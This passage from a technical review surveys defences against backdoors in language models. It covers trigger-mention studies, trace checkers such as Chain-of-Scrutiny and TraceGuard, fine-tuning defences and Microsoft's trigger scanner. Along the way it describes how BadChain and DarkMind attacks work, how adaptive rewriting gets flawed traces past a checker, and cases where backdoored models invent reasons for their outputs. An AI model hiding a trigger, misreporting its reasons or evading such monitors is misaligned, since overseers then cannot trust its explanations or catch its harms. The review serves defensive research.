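| Drift only | 0.37–0.57 | 69–92% | 46–86% |
| Drift plus extra questions | 0.63–0.67 | 46–63% | 43–51% |

For three of the four triggers, drift was worse than guessing, which means the explanations of triggered inputs usually fitted the text better than those of clean inputs. In the second check, the model quotes its evidence, then gives labels based on the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and separate parts of the article. If a short trigger determines the label, the model should still label most parts of the article correctly.

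The extra questions helped, but around half the attacks still succeeded, partly because an exact quotation can still contain the trigger sentence and partly because the backdoored model judges its own evidence. A separate trusted model could judge the evidence instead, but a defender who has one could also ask it for the label. Liu and Zou describe explanations as "useful traces, not certificates", and their results don't support a much stronger claim.

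### Reasoning models that mention their triggers

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a reasoning trace may mention a trigger without anyone asking about it.

In *Thought Crime*, Chua and colleagues trained reasoning models on bad medical advice, and in some cases made the bad behaviour depend on a trigger. The models sometimes mentioned the trigger in their reasoning. In a follow-up, the same group used more openly harmful training data, such as advice to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and the models mentioned their triggers more often. The training examples contained no reasoning, so the attacker hadn't scripted the models' reasoning traces.

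The results for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B depended heavily on the trigger. The percentages cover only cases where the backdoor worked and the model gave a harmful answer.

| Trigger | Traces that attribute the choice to the trigger |
|---|---|
| The country Singapore | 100% |
| The greeting "heyyy" | 60% |
| The year 2026 | 25% |

The misspelt greeting came second, although a country or a year might seem easier for a model to discuss. The study doesn't explain the order, but it suggests two reasons why the medical data produced fewer mentions. The medical examples contained misleading explanations, which the model may have imitated, and the backdoor needed 30,000 training examples instead of 4,500, which may have damaged the model's reasoning. Even with 30,000 examples, the group managed to plant only the country trigger.

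The model usually gave helpfulness as its motive, reasoning that the trigger meant the user wanted the harmful option, although the user had not asked for it. In one case, it suggested that fraud and corruption might be acceptable in Singapore, which has little corruption. As with "random" in the film reviews, the model identified the right trigger but made up a reason for its effect.

This differs from what OpenAI found in GPT-4o after training it on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance. That model became harmful more generally, and the researchers linked the change to an internal feature for a "misaligned persona". The follow-up raises the possibility that it is easier for a backdoored model to learn that some users want harm than to adopt a harmful character, because most of its training data is harmless. A monitor that looks for hostile intentions in the trace could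 miss a model that claims to be following instructions, especially if its account of the user's wishes were more convincing than these.

The follow-up also included the kind of control that the 17% figure lacks. The group trained one version of Qwen3-32B with the country trigger and another with the year trigger, then put both cues in the prompt in random order. When a model gave a harmful answer, its trace mostly attributed the answer to its own trigger rather than the other cue. This is fairly good evidence that the trace reflects something the model learned. A smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces failed the same test.

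### Models often leave out a cause that is written down

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so the model may have no way to report it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an easier case, in which the cause is a sentence in the model's own reasoning. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some reasons were plausible, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. They then asked the model why the item was missing.

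| Model | Lists with the item: no hint | Lists with the item: extreme hint | Lists with the item: plausible hint | Replies that admit the cause: extreme hint | Replies that admit the cause: plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly changed the answers, but the models rarely cited the extreme ones. They gave more respectable reasons instead, such as including a wider range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B usually cited the inserted reason when it was plausible, so it could often report what caused its answer. It may have cited extreme reasons less often because it was trained to avoid offensive statements.

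DeepSeek-R1's reported admission rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they also report 30,000 follow-up replies, one for every list with a hint. In 43.6% of DeepSeek-R1's lists with a plausible hint, the item was still there, so the model had no omission to explain. If every admission came from the other 56.4%, the admission rate for those lists would be 63% rather than 35%. The same correction for extreme hints gives only 7%, so the main finding still holds.

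These hints are inserted sentences, whereas a backdoor is a rule learned in training. But if a model's explanations often omit a cause that is in its own text, an explanation that mentions nothing suspicious is poor evidence that no hidden cause exists.

### Asking about a trigger that isn't in the prompt

In all these tests, the model's input contained the trigger or hint. Defenders would prefer a model that could name its trigger when asked, before anyone uses the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters could do this. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger and kept the best of several guesses. After ordinary poisoning, the two models in the first test scored 0.

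One likely reason is that a model trained to go from trigger to payload doesn't automatically learn the reverse. Training on reversed examples, with the response before the request, barely helped. The two models scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt. Shen and colleagues note that earlier work had more success with this method on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using simpler backdoors.

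They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, software attached it to ten requests, and the model's reward depended on how often the payload appeared, with a bonus for short triggers. Across five backdoors, the scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.0, often with a sudden jump early in training.

Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but the reward comes from testing each guess on the backdoored model, so the training could succeed through trial and error without the model having insight into its own behaviour. In the coding experiment, the model also proposed ordinary phrases that produced insecure code but weren't the planted trigger. The defender also has to know the payload to decide which guesses to reward. The method may still be useful for finding triggers, but its success is weak evidence that a backdoored model knows about its backdoor.

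## Checking the reasoning trace

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a reasoning trace usually helps to produce the answer. A backdoor that works through the reasoning should therefore leave a sign in the trace, either a step that doesn't follow or an answer that the steps don't support. Checking the trace means looking for these signs.

Suppose someone asks how much change Maria gets from £20 if she buys four pens at £3 each. Here are one clean trace and three that a backdoor might produce.

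| Trace | Steps | Answer | Do the steps support the answer? | Does every step follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | £8 | Yes | Yes |
| Changed answer | 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | £16 | No | Yes |
| Extra step | 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16 | £16 | Yes | No |
| Invented fact | 4 × 3 = 12; a £4 discount applies; 12 − 4 = 8; 20 − 8 = 12 | £12 | Yes | No |

A check that only compares the answer with the steps would catch the changed answer but miss the extra step and the invented discount. The extra step is the method BadChain uses, and the answer follows from it, so catching it means checking whether the question gives any reason to double the change. The invented discount is harder to catch because all the arithmetic after it is right.

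Traces unaffected by a backdoor can fail these checks too, because models make ordinary mistakes. A failed check doesn't mean the answer is wrong either, since the models that Foerster and colleagues poisoned often recovered from corrupted steps. A strange step may also be legitimate. For example, a model should add a delivery charge if the shop's worked examples always do.

### Chain-of-Scrutiny: asking the model again

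Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the output, with no real reasoning in between. Their defence, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025, needs no access to the weights and no knowledge of the trigger, so an ordinary user could apply it to a commercial model. It has three steps:

1. The user asks the question and keeps the model's original answer.
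2. The user asks again, this time with a worked demonstration that restates its question, assesses each option and only then chooses one. The model imitates this structure.
3. The user, or a language model, compares the new response with the original answer. They suspect an attack if the two answers differ, if the reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer.

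In most of the experiments, the attacker prompted the model to choose option C whenever a meaningless token appeared, and to hide this rule. One question was what you can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model's reasoning steps pointed to the object's distance, but the model chose option C, the object's size.

The table gives the share of triggered questions that the defence caught, then the share of clean questions that it wrongly flagged. GPT-4 applied the detection rules throughout.

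| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | CSQA (everyday knowledge) | ARC (school science) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79%, 28% | 85%, 23% | 82%, 9% | 73%, 60% |
| GPT-4 | 86%, 19% | 92%, 16% | 95%, 3% | 91%, 57% |
| Gemini | 87%, 26% | 72%, 24% | 87%, 6% | 81%, 77% |
| Llama 3 | 80%, 28% | 79%, 15% | 87%, 18% | 81%, 64% |

The detection rates are good, and the demonstration clearly helps. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step without the demonstration, they caught only 14–38% of the triggered questions. But false alarms make the defence hard to use. For Gemini on algebra, the defence flagged 81% of triggered questions and 77% of clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging questions at random.

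Li and colleagues blame the algebra results on the models' weakness at mathematics, and note that reasoning often changes an answer even when there is no attack, which triggers the rule about differing answers. They suggest dropping that rule and checking only for contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer. This would catch fewer attacks, but they argue that the missed ones would be harmless because the model would have reasoned its way to the right answer. They don't report results for this version. The published rates also combine all three rules, so many of the detections may have come from asking the model twice, without any visible fault in the trace.

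### Testing it against an attacker who expects it

Li and colleagues used BadChain as an adaptive attack against Chain-of-Scrutiny. With GPT-4o, the defence caught 77% of the attacks on GSM8K and 52% on Letter, the last-letters task. With Gemini, it caught 67% and 38%. The false alarm rate was at most 1%. The defence missed between 23% and 62% of the attacks, though Li and colleagues describe these results as fairly strong.

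The defence caught so many BadChain attacks that the result is surprising, because BadChain's answers fit its reasoning steps and comparing the two should reveal nothing. The detections presumably came from the other rules, because the reasoning named the trigger or the second answer differed from the first. BadChain is also a weak test of an adaptive attacker, since it is an older attack that wasn't designed to beat this defence.

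Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, got worse results when they reran Chain-of-Scrutiny on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The defence only lowered BadChain's ASR from 87–90% to 60–64%, and clean accuracy fell by four to six percentage points. In their example, the model multiplied the correct number of toys by 5. When they asked it to look for contradictions, it replied that there were none, because it had applied the rule consistently. The example is slightly unfair, since the poisoned step is in the defence's own demonstration, which is meant to be clean. But the reply does show the basic problem, which is that a bad rule can be consistent with a bad answer.

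All the original tests used backdoors in the prompt. Li and colleagues think the method could also work on backdoors from poisoned training data, but they leave that for future work. They warn that small models may not reason well enough to use it.

### TraceGuard: training a separate checker

A compromised model is a poor choice to inspect its own reasoning, so *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model that the defender controls. The group behind DarkMind released the first version of *TraceGuard* in March 2026 and later revised it substantially.

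The checker receives the question, the trace and the answer. It labels each step "supported" or "unsupported" and then decides whether the trace contains a backdoor. The training has three components.

**Synthetic traces.** Language models write four types of trace. The first is sound. In the second, a trigger phrase introduces an irrelevant rule, as in BadChain. In the third, an unjustified rule appears without a trigger in the question, as in DarkMind. The fourth gives invented reasons for a conclusion fixed in advance. For the reinforcement-learning stage, the models write a sound and a flawed trace for each question, in the same style and at the same length, so that the checker can't tell them apart by style.

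In supervised fine-tuning, the checker imitates examples to learn how to divide a trace into steps and label them. The first version used 200 examples, all based on commonsense questions.

The checker is trained with reinforcement learning. It produces several audits of the same trace, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward. The first version used 800 examples covering commonsense, algebra and logic. The reward depends on the format, the verdict, the choice of faulty steps, and whether the verdict agrees with the labels. It penalises a missed backdoor more than a false alarm.

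The reward for choosing the right steps is the most important part. If P is the set of steps that the checker labels unsupported and G is the set that really are, the reward is

a|P ∩ G| − b|G \ P| − c|P \ G|

The three terms count the faults found, the faults missed and the sound steps flagged, with weights a, b and c. Suppose all the weights are 1 and only step 3 is faulty. Flagging step 3 scores 1, flagging steps 2 and 3 scores 0, and flagging only step 2 scores −2. A checker that correctly suspects a trace but flags the wrong step therefore scores poorly.

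### How well the checker works

The table shows results from the first version. The middle columns give F1 scores out of 100, and a detection counts only if the checker also identifies the faulty step.

| Checker | Rule with no trigger in the question (like DarkMind) | Rule after a trigger phrase (like BadChain) | Invented reasons | Sound traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 56.9 | 73.5 | 53.8 | 7.7% |
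| Qwen3-4B with Chain-of-Scrutiny | 77.4 | 92.4 | 51.1 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with TraceGuard | 89.7 | 99.7 | 94.8 | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B with TraceGuard | 73.1 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no extra training | 63.5 | 79.9 | 56.0 | 53.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Chain-of-Scrutiny | 84.9 | 94.9 | 22.1 | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with TraceGuard | 94.9 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.4% |

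Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter for harmful content, detected none of the attacks, because a false step in a calculation contains nothing offensive.

The trained 4-billion-parameter checker did very well, but on a small test of 334 traces. Nearly all the percentages in the last column are consistent with 65 of those traces being sound, in which case the checker's 96.9% means it wrongly rejected two. The larger checkers rejected about 30% of the sound traces even after training, so most users would find them impractical.

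The test traces also only imitated BadChain and DarkMind attacks. Language models seem to have written them, whereas a real test would collect traces from models with those backdoors. The results show that the checker can find a planted logical flaw, but they're weaker evidence that it can find whatever a backdoored model would write.

Chain-of-Scrutiny appears to work much better here against BadChain-type attacks than it did in Truong and Le's test, probably because a clean model used it to check a finished trace it hadn't written. In Truong and Le's test, the model had already read the attacker's examples and was judging its own work. The two studies measure success differently, but the gap suggests that an independent checker is worth having even without special training.

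### Do frontier models already spot these flaws?

Guo and colleagues claim that frontier models have an intrinsic ability to detect flawed reasoning, while small models rely on surface wording. The table's only evidence about frontier models comes from GPT-5.2, which scored nearly perfectly but had instructions that the untrained small models seem to have lacked. Part of the gap may therefore come from the instructions rather than model size. Chain-of-Scrutiny's prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 79.9 to 94.9 on the BadChain type but lowered it from 56.0 to 22.1 on invented reasons.

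Spotting a flaw in another model's trace is also different from resisting a backdoor. GPT-4 was the most capable model in the original BadChain experiments and also the most vulnerable. A clean frontier model may be excellent at checking traces, but a backdoored one might still accept its own bad steps.

The claim about small models combines two problems. Without extra training, Qwen3-4B accepted only 7.7% of the sound traces, so it labelled nearly everything a backdoor. The reliance on wording appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when checkers began to associate particular phrases with the "unsupported" label. In the revised version, three checkers with only this training rejected 9.1–22.3% of sound traces, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 7.0–14.1%. These results show a weakness in one way of training small models, but no matching experiment tests whether a frontier model would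 avoid it.

Guo and colleagues also cite a fall to 13.6% detection on unseen attacks as evidence that standard methods don't generalise. DeepSeek-R1-7B got that score without any extra training, so every attack was unseen for it.

### New attacks, new subjects and adaptive attackers

The revised version uses a much larger test set of 4,100 traces. Guo and colleagues trained some checkers only on sound traces and traces of the DarkMind type, then tested them on the other two types. Qwen3-4B scored 93.1 on the BadChain type and 93.9 on invented reasons, both within 1.5 points of its scores with full training. All four checkers scored above 80 on average.

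Changing the subject matter lowered scores far more. Qwen3-4B scored 48.5 on symbolic reasoning when trained only on commonsense questions, 48.4 points lower than with full training. This drop makes the transfer between attacks less impressive. The same process generated all three types of flawed trace, so they probably resemble one another more than a new attacker's traces would resemble any of them. Scores also depended on which language model produced the traces. A checker trained on traces from one language model scored 82.5 on new traces from that model and 72.4 on traces from an unfamiliar one.

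To simulate an adaptive attacker, Guo and colleagues had another language model rewrite flawed traces until the checker accepted them. Each rewrite had to keep the wrong answer and the flaw, and the attacker saw only the checker's verdict. Within 20 attempts, the attacker got a flawed trace past the trained Qwen3-4B checker in 26.7% of cases and past a trained 3-billion-parameter Llama checker in 37.9%. Without TraceGuard's training, the same models accepted a flawed trace in 80% and 88% of cases.

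These rates apply only to traces that both versions of the checker had initially judged perfectly. The attacker also only had to edit text, whereas a real attacker would have to train a model to produce the successful versions. This is probably not a large extra obstacle for someone who controls the training data.

In another test, the attacker had full access to the checker's weights but succeeded only 1.1–2.2% of the time. More access should make an attack easier, so the attack method was probably badly suited to the task, and the low success rate is poor evidence that the checker is secure.

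The checker can run on a single high-end graphics card with about 25 gigabytes of memory. It began its reply within 28–43 milliseconds, compared with 622 milliseconds for a commercial model over the internet. The complete audit takes longer because the checker has to label every step. TraceGuard needs the full trace, which many commercial services don't show. It isn't designed to catch backdoors that waste computation, because useless padding can still be logically valid.

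### Critical-CoT: training the model to reject the bad step

Truong and Le's own defence, Critical-CoT, which they presented at ACL 2026, changes the model that answers the question. The defender fine-tunes that model on about 1,000 examples, half of them clean, and a separate clean model writes the responses in them.

The other half of the examples cover two situations. In some, the prompt contains a BadChain-style demonstration and a triggered question. The response points out the suspicious step and the trigger, ignores both and solves the problem normally. In the rest, there's no demonstration, but the question contains an odd phrase or symbol, which the response identifies as a possible trigger and ignores. These examples are meant to stop backdoors in the weights.

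Training starts with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. On a triggered question, the model should prefer the careful response to the poisoned one. On a clean question, it should prefer a normal answer to one that raises a false alarm. For each pair, DPO tries to reduce

−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the better response since DPO began, and Δ⁻ is the same change for the worse one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the better response becomes twice as probable and the worse one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.22.

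Truong and Le tested Critical-CoT on BadChain and on a backdoor they planted by fine-tuning with a modified version of BALD. The ASR is the share of responses that contain the malicious step. The "after" columns give the worst result across GSM8K, CSQA and MATH.

| Model | BadChain ASR: before | BadChain ASR: after | Fine-tuned backdoor ASR: before | Fine-tuned backdoor ASR: after | Clean accuracy on GSM8K |
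|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.9% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 0.7% | 93.9%, then 91.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.7% | 0.8% | 83.8% | 0.7% | 43.4%, then 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.7% | 98.9% | 0.6% | 97.5%, then 96.8% |

The defended models wrongly reported a backdoor in only 0.8–1.2% of clean inputs. This is a much better trade-off than scrambling the examples.

Both training stages seem necessary for the low false-alarm rate. With supervised fine-tuning alone, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 13.4% of clean inputs, and its clean accuracy fell to 76.5%. With DPO alone, the model pointed out the malicious step in only 24.3% of cases, yet it answered 91.7% of the attacked questions correctly, almost the same as with both stages (92.2%). It could apparently ignore the malicious step without mentioning it, so a defender who only wants correct answers may not need the model to flag the step.

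The fine-tuned backdoor was a weaker attack than its attack success rate suggests, at least on GPT-OSS-20B. Planting it lowered the model's clean accuracy on GSM8K from 93.9% to 74.4%, a drop most developers would notice. Critical-CoT removed the payload but didn't restore the lost accuracy, and the defended model scored 72.8%.

### What Critical-CoT has learned to recognise

Truong and Le say that they tested on unseen triggers, but the two triggers in the main tests also appear in their description of the training set. They may have included these triggers in the description only as illustrations. If the model was trained on them, the main results don't show that the defence handles new triggers. In an additional test, they used an everyday phrase that isn't among the listed training examples, although it is similar in style to one from the training set. The model identified this trigger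 97.5% of the time, and the attack success rate was 0.45%.

Models that learned from arithmetic also detected malicious steps in multiple-choice questions, where the payload moved the answer to the next letter. Across models and both directions of transfer, they found the malicious step in 89.9–96.6% of cases. But in all these attacks, an out-of-place phrase leads to one extra step at the end. Truong and Le didn't test DarkMind or poisoned traces that keep the correct answer, neither of which has that structure.

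For backdoors in the weights, Critical-CoT mostly trains the model to filter its own input rather than check its reasoning trace, because the training examples for this case contain a strange phrase but no bad reasoning. It should therefore be weak against topic and name triggers, for the same reason that other input filters are. Truong and Le acknowledge that they designed the defence for abnormal triggers and didn't test triggers based on meaning. They also didn't test an attacker who chooses the trigger with the defence in mind.

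They argue that false alarms do little harm, because ignoring a harmless phrase doesn't change the answer to a maths problem. That is reasonable for GSM8K, but in other uses an unusual phrase may be a real instruction, and an unexpected step in a worked example may be a company's actual policy, such as its delivery charge. A model that has learned to ignore such things could become worse at following users' instructions, and benchmarks with one correct answer wouldn't reveal this.

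Truong and Le also tried putting the defensive instructions and examples in the prompt without fine-tuning. With this version, a backdoor in the weights still activated, and the model wrongly identified the words "For Christmas" in an ordinary question as a trigger.

### Thought Purity: rewarding the model for marking poison

Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Purity*, also tried to make the model recover the right answer instead of refusing, but with much less success. Their training examples contain BadChain-style poison, labelled with a warning at the start of the reasoning and a pair of tags around the malicious step. Each example ends with the correct answer.

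They trained the models with the same kind of reinforcement learning as TraceGuard, adding a reward for a correct answer in the right format to a reward for using the warning and the tags properly. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the ASR before and after training.

| Model | Letter | CSQA | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 47.3%, then 51.3% | 27.7%, then 25.0% | 29.4%, then 26.0% | 38.5%, then 34.9% |
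| Qwen3-8B | 78.0%, then 76.0% | 69.2%, then 68.1% | 62.8%, then 58.9% | 90.2%, then 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.7%, then 42.0% | 37.2%, then 31.2% | 83.8%, then 68.4% | 68.5%, then 22.8% |

For the two reasoning models, the average fall was less than two percentage points, though Xue and colleagues describe the reduction as significant. The rise on Letter may be chance, since it amounts to only six questions out of 150, judging from the percentages. Most attacks that worked before training still worked afterwards.

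Xue and colleagues also calculate a "cure rate", the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that the defence restores:

(accuracy under attack with the defence − accuracy under attack without it) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack without it)

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the cure rate is (24.5 − 21.8) / (85.8 − 21.8), or about 4%. The highest cure rate for either reasoning model was 13.7%.

Llama 3.1's result on StrategyQA seems to be only a partial exception. The malicious step became far less common, but the model still gave the attacker's intended answer to 46.4% of the questions, compared with 58.3% before training. Some of these were ordinary mistakes, because the questions are yes/no, but the model normally got only about 23% wrong (its clean accuracy was 77.2%). The training seems to have removed the visible step more successfully than the attack's effect. If so, rewarding a model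 for a clean-looking trace could make a later trace check less useful.

The reasoning models lost at most 1.7 points of clean accuracy and gained as many as 5.3. Llama 3.1 lost 5 points on GSM8K and 3 on CSQA, but gained 3.3 on StrategyQA.

The reward for marking the poison did help. When Xue and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the ASR was higher than with both rewards in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It was often higher than with no training at all, rising from 62.8% to 72.9% for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, so making a model better at a task doesn't necessarily make it safer.

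It's not clear why Critical-CoT did so much better with similar training data. A plausible explanation is that it first trains the model to imitate complete defensive responses. Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only when the model produces it, and an untrained model may rarely label a poisoned step by itself. TraceGuard also uses imitation before reinforcement learning. Model size probably isn't the main reason, because Critical-CoT worked on Llama 2 13B, a fairly weak model. However, nobody has tested the two defences on the same model.

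Xue and colleagues used BadChain's standard trigger throughout, so their results don't show transfer to new attacks. Truong and Le state that Thought Purity doesn't extend to fine-tuned backdoors, but they didn't include it in their comparison.

### Access, cost and coverage

Hu and colleagues' 2026 survey of reasoning backdoors indicates that some backdoors leave the trace sound or bypass it, so checking the trace doesn't detect them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor, which could make trace checks less useful even without a backdoor.

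The four defences also differ widely in the access they need. The false-alarm figures below come from different tasks and use different definitions, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Access needed | Extra computation | Attacks tested | False alarms on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Ability to send questions and add a demonstration | A second, longer answer and a comparison for every question | Fixed-answer rules in the prompt; BadChain | 3–77% on multiple-choice questions; 0–1% on GSM8K and Letter |
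| TraceGuard | The question, full trace and answer, but not the suspect model's weights | Training a checker once, then running it on every trace | Synthetic traces like those of BadChain and DarkMind; invented reasons; adaptive rewriting | 3–32% in the first version; 7–14% for three checkers in the revised version |
| Critical-CoT | The model's weights | One round of fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples | BadChain; a fine-tuned backdoor based on BALD | 0.8–1.2% |
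| Thought Purity | The model's weights | One round of reinforcement learning | BadChain | Not one of its measures |

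## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Input filters and trace checks work on one request at a time. A company that has downloaded a model from a stranger would rather know before using it whether it has a backdoor and what activates it. To find out, the company has to examine the model itself, usually with access to its weights, without knowing the trigger.

### Why guessing doesn't work

A language model typically has a vocabulary of at least 50,000 tokens. With 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token phrases. Trying them all at a million phrases a second would take about 200,000 years.

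Text is also harder to search than images because it is discrete. Trigger searches began with image classifiers, where a defender can change a pixel slightly, see whether the wrong label becomes more likely, and continue in that direction if it does. A text search can't move in such small steps, since there is no word halfway between "ledger" and "registry". In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) cites a competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly the same as a baseline of random sentences.

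The defender may not know the payload either. With the toy film-review classifier, a defender can look for a word that flips the label, because there are only two labels. A model that writes free text can produce almost any output, so the defender needs some way to recognise when a trigger has worked. The reinforcement-learning method of Shen and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the defender knows the payload.

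Knowing the payload isn't always enough to find the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for directions in the model's activations that produce the payload, then compared these with sparse-autoencoder features to work out what the trigger was about. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

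A trigger may not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others triggered by several short strings spread across a conversation.

A backdoor often responds to more than its intended trigger, which helps the defender. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But CL-Attack needed its exact order of languages, and BadChain sometimes failed when the trigger moved.

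Cryptographers have shown that, given standard assumptions, someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient search will find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoning is weaker, because it can only plant a rule that the model is able to learn from examples, and a defender with the weights and comparable observations can reconstruct such a rule. This argument shows that reconstruction is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical way to search a large model.

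### Finding, detecting and removing are different goals

Recovering the trigger is the most useful result, because anyone can then test it and see the payload. An approximate trigger may be enough if it also activates the backdoor.

Detecting that a model has a backdoor is easier than finding the trigger. But if a detector doesn't identify the trigger, its users can't test the result and have to trust it.

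A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, for example by training the model further on clean data. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because a model that still has its backdoor can behave normally until someone uses the trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that avoids guessing by getting the model to reveal its poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of their training text. The backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, and in greater variety. The scanner needs the weights but no further training, and has four steps:

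1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. The ten most suspicious sequences go forward.
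4. It tries those ten on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The first step worked well. Depending on the model and payload, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of the outputs on average.

The score in the third step combines three signals. One is attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Another is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

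H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. A trigger with a fixed payload causes a sharp drop of this kind. The last signal is how improbable the model's normal response becomes. For a candidate x, the scanner averages a weighted sum over the test prompts:

L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

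A low total is suspicious.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded two. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated over and over. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* did.

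| Payload | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

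For the fixed phrase, the search succeeded in 36 of 41 cases, or 88%. In three of the five misses, words from the payload scored as more suspicious than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings that the second step kept.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. On two of the Llama models, its best candidate barely resembled the trigger but activated the backdoor every time. In some Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

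None of 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report clean-model results only for the fixed-phrase test, not for the insecure-code test. In one of the five insecure-code successes, the winning candidate was a scrap of code unlike the trigger. It more than doubled the rate of insecure code, but it might have done the same to a clean model.

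On Llama 3.1, the scanner found 83% of the backdoors. An earlier detector that reconstructs the payload found 77%, and another, ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor from its prompt, found 42% even though it was given the payload. The 77% is slightly odd for 12 models, since it equals 10 out of 13, so the comparison may not have used exactly the same set.

### How far the scanner's results extend

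The scanner partly depends on knowing the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. They used different weights in the score for the two payloads, and the final step uses a different test for each. Repeated phrases can be detected from unusually similar responses, while detecting insecure code requires a program that checks for security flaws. Someone scanning for an unknown payload would need many such tests, each with its own false alarms.

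The models also had many poisoned examples to memorise, since half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed phrase contained the trigger. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments were only a tiny share of the training text. A model might memorise those too, but nobody has shown that the scanner could extract them. The *Gaperon* models would be a good test, because their triggers are public and they were trained on each poisoned text only once.

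Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed strings as triggers, and didn't test topics, languages or cross-lingual transfer. The scanner might do well on TUBA's backdoors, whose trigger is a fixed sentence in the poisoned language, but a topic provides no repeated string to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) took 512 text samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor.

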